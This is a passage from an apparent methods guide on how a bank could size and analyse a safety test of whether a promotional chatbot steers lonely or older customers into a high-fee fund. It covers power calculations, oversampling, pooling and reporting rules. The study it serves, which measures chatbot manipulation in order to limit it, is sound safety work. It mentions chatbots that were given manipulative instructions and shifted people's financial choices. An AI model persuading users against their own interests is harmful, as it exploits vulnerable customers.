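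Several questions per trait are better than one because single answers are unreliable. Among the 3,712 households in the survey that Bakshi and colleagues used, 41% gave a different answer to the risk question two years later, and the two answers correlated at only 0.47. Some of these changes were real, since the financial crisis fell between the two interviews. But if all the instability were noise, the study would need about 2.1 times as many people to detect a moderator as with a perfect measure. Averaging three equally good questions would raise the reliability to about 0.73 and reduce that figure to 1.4.

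Scores are also better than labels such as "elderly", which can put a man of 66 and his neighbour of 64 in different groups. If scores follow a bell curve and the chatbot's effect rises steadily with them, splitting people at the median loses about 36% of the information, so 1,000 participants provide only as much information as about 640 would with full scores. If the bank records age as a number, it can also fit a curve and look for the U shape that earlier persuasion research found.

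The sample should cover the whole range of each trait. MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?* notes that restricting the range of a variable makes a moderator harder to detect. Recruiting equal numbers from each decade of age would include far more people over 75 than a typical online panel does, and still leave enough middle-aged people to show a dip.

### How many people

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with two groups, lonely people and everyone else. Suppose first that 20% of people choose the high-fee fund after talking with the neutral chatbot and 30% do so after talking with the promotional one. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. This gives

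people per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and 7.85 is 2.8 squared, before rounding. Here it comes to 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290 people per arm and 580 in total.

Now suppose the promotional chatbot raises the share to 40% among lonely people and 30% among others, from 20% in both groups. The effect is 20 points for lonely people and 10 for the rest. Statisticians call the difference between these effects, 10 points, an interaction. Its estimate combines the sampling errors of four cells:

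people per cell = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 600

The bank therefore needs about 2,400 people, half of them lonely. In an unselected sample, the lonely cells would be much smaller, and their sampling error would dominate the result. If a share s of the sample is lonely, the total is

people in all = 1,570 × [0.40 ÷ s + 0.37 ÷ (1 − s)]

| Share of the sample that is lonely | People needed |
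|---|---|
| 50% | 2,400 |
| 30% | 2,900 |
| 17% | 4,400 |
| 10% | 6,900 |
| 5% | 13,200 |

Oversampling lonely people means recruiting more of them than their share of the population. If a tenth of the population is lonely, the bank must give the loneliness questionnaire to about 12,000 people to find 1,200 who qualify. At 20p per questionnaire and £4 per conversation, the study would cost about £12,000. An unselected sample of 6,900 people who all completed the questionnaire and the conversation would cost about £29,000.

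These figures assume a large interaction. If only 35% of lonely people chose the fund after talking with the promotional chatbot, the bank would need about 9,500 people even with oversampling. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) describes the general problem in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. In an experiment with two equal groups, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of the average effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is only a quarter as large. Standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so raising that ratio fourfold takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

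The factor of 16 depends on the second assumption. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction, explained* (2023), Gelman points out that if the effect is 10 in one group and 30 in the other, the interaction is as large as the average effect and the factor falls to 4. With effects of 0 and 40, the factor falls to 1. The bank's expected effects of 10 and 20 points imply a factor of about 9. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* classifies interactions into 12 shapes and recommends sample sizes, which would help testers who expect a different pattern.

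A bank that can't afford 2,400 people could recruit as many as it can afford and state how precise the estimate will be. Lakens's *Sample Size Justification* lists limited resources and desired accuracy among the legitimate reasons for a sample size. With 1,200 people, half of them lonely, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 10 points either side of the estimated interaction, and even with 2,400 it would extend 7 points.

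### Avoiding false subgroup findings

Small studies can miss differences between subgroups and exaggerate the ones they find. Gelman calculates that a study with an 80% chance of detecting an average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. When such an interaction reaches statistical significance, the estimate is on average more than three times too large. A bank that found in a small trial that lonely customers were much more susceptible would probably be overstating the difference.

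Testing many traits raises the chance of a false positive. If none of ten unrelated traits matters, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will look significant.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns against concluding that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one and not in the other. If the chatbot has exactly the same effect on lonely people and others, and the bank has an 80% chance of detecting it in each group, there is a 32% chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) that the effect will be significant in just one group. The bank has to test the difference between the two groups' effects directly.

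The usual safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. The bank might name loneliness as its main trait and treat the others as exploratory. If it gave four traits equal status and corrected for testing all of them, it would need about 3,400 people instead of 2,400. Preregistration also keeps failed predictions visible. Salvi and colleagues had predicted that a "Sponsored" label would reduce persuasion. With the label and a warning, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them, but the difference was not significant.

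The bank should also state in its plan how it will measure the size of an effect. Suppose the chatbot raises the share who choose the fund from 40% to 60% among lonely people and from 10% to 20% among others. In percentage points, the effect on lonely people is twice as large. But the odds ratio is 2.25 in both groups, so an analyst using odds ratios would report that loneliness is not a moderator. Percentage points suit a safety test better because they convert directly into numbers of customers.

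### Pooling and reweighting

Some groups will be small however carefully the bank recruits. Suppose the chatbot's effect is 10 points overall but 24 points among people over 75, with only 60 of them in each arm. Partial pooling moves the estimate for a small group towards the overall result:

pooled effect = w × (group's own effect) + (1 − w) × (overall effect), with w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the group's estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across groups. With s = 8.2 points and τ = 5, w is 0.27 and the pooled effect is about 14 points. With 600 people in each arm, s would fall to 2.6 and the pooled effect would be about 21. Pooling guards against false alarms based on a few people, but it will understate the danger if a small group really is much more susceptible, so the bank should publish the unpooled figure too. The bank also has to estimate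 τ from the data, which is difficult with only three or four groups.

Because half the sample is lonely, the bank's raw average effect would be 15 points, the midpoint of 20 and 10. To estimate the average effect among its customers, a tenth of whom are lonely, the bank weights each group by its share of customers: 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 points. This weighted average is about as precise as an average from 1,500 unselected people. Oversampling makes the average somewhat less precise but allows a much better comparison between groups.

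Reweighting requires knowing how common each trait is among users. A bank knows its customers' ages but would have to survey them about loneliness. Weights also can't make up for people the study never reached. If the lonely people on a panel are all comfortable with computers, counting them more heavily won't reveal how a chatbot affects lonely people who aren't.

### Correcting simulated results with a human sample

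Simulated users could make stage two slightly more precise. The bank would create a simulated twin of each participant, plus a much larger set of simulated people with the same mix of traits, and have them all make the same choice. It would then apply the correction that Hullman and colleagues describe to each cell separately. In this example, λ, the weight on the simulated results, is 0.35:

| Share choosing the high-fee fund | Participants | Their twins | Larger simulated sample | Corrected estimate |
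|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely, promotional chatbot | 41% | 60% | 62% | 41.7% |
| Lonely, neutral chatbot | 21% | 26% | 25% | 20.7% |
| Others, promotional chatbot | 31% | 46% | 45% | 30.7% |
| Others, neutral chatbot | 20% | 24% | 24% | 20.0% |

In the first row, the corrected value is 41 − 0.35 × (60 − 62) = 41.7. The estimated interaction is 16 points using the larger simulated sample alone, 9 using the participants alone, and about 10 after correction.

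Nearly all of the estimate's precision would come from the human data. If the simulations brought the same 13% gain as in the study of moral dilemmas, the bank could recruit about 2,100 people instead of 2,400. Giving the simulations full weight (λ = 1) would raise the variance of the estimate by about 30% compared with using no simulation, if predictions and real choices vary equally and correlate at 0.35.

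### What to report

The bank could report the average effect, the effect in each group, or the effect in the worst-affected group. If stage two turned out as planned, the results would be:

| Reporting rule | Result in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Average, weighted to match customers | 11 (7 to 15) |
| Each group | Lonely: 20 (15 to 25); others: 10 (5 to 15) |
| Worst-affected group | 20 (15 to 25) |

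The average is useful for comparing one version of the chatbot with the next, but it doesn't show that lonely customers are affected twice as much. Reporting the results for each group does, though with many groups some differences will be due to chance.

Reporting only the worst-affected group tends to overstate the effect. Suppose the bank divides its 2,400 participants into ten equal groups and the true effect is 10 points in all of them. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 18 or 19 points by chance alone. The bank can avoid this by naming the groups in advance and widening the intervals to allow for the number of groups. It could also use half the data to find the worst-affected group and the other half to measure the effect in that group.

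The upper end of the interval matters most for deciding whether to release the chatbot. If the bank had to delay release only when it found statistically significant harm, it could pass by testing very few people. Requiring the upper end to stay below a set limit would instead give a bank confident in its chatbot a reason to recruit more people. For a measured effect of 10 points, the upper end would be 25 points with 60 people per arm and 15 with 600. Statistics can't determine how large an effect is acceptable, and the bank should decide that before it sees the results.

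None of these rules would expose a susceptible 2% who have no measured trait in common.

### Whether to test more topics instead

The bank could run a simple test on four topics, with about 290 people per arm in each, using no more participants than one comparison between lonely people and others would need. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the chatbot with manipulative instructions raised the share of people who changed sides by 30 percentage points in finance but only 9 in health, compared with the cards. Some of that 21-point gap reflects more persuasive health cards, but the gap is much larger than the 3.9 points that Jones and colleagues found for a standard deviation in need for cognition. A developer of a general-purpose chatbot who has tested only one topic would probably learn more from testing a second than from adding a loneliness questionnaire.

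But the bank can do both with the same 2,400 people. It could assign 600 to each of four topics, such as savings, pensions, loans and insurance, with equal numbers of lonely people and others in each. Every topic would have 300 people per arm, enough to detect a rise from 20% to 30%. Across the four topics, each of the four cells would have 600 people, enough to detect an average interaction of 10 points. The bank would also have to screen people for loneliness and write three more harmless tasks.

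This design can't show whether loneliness matters more for pensions than for loans. Detecting a 10-point difference in the effect of loneliness between one pair of topics and the other would take nearly 10,000 people. The design could also miss loneliness as a moderator if loneliness made people more susceptible on some topics and less so on others.

With only 600 people, the bank should choose the topic where customers could lose most and test the average effect. It should still measure age, loneliness, need for cognition and trust beforehand. Researchers would learn little from one study of that size about how any of these affects susceptibility, but they could combine the results if several developers used the same questionnaires and published their data.
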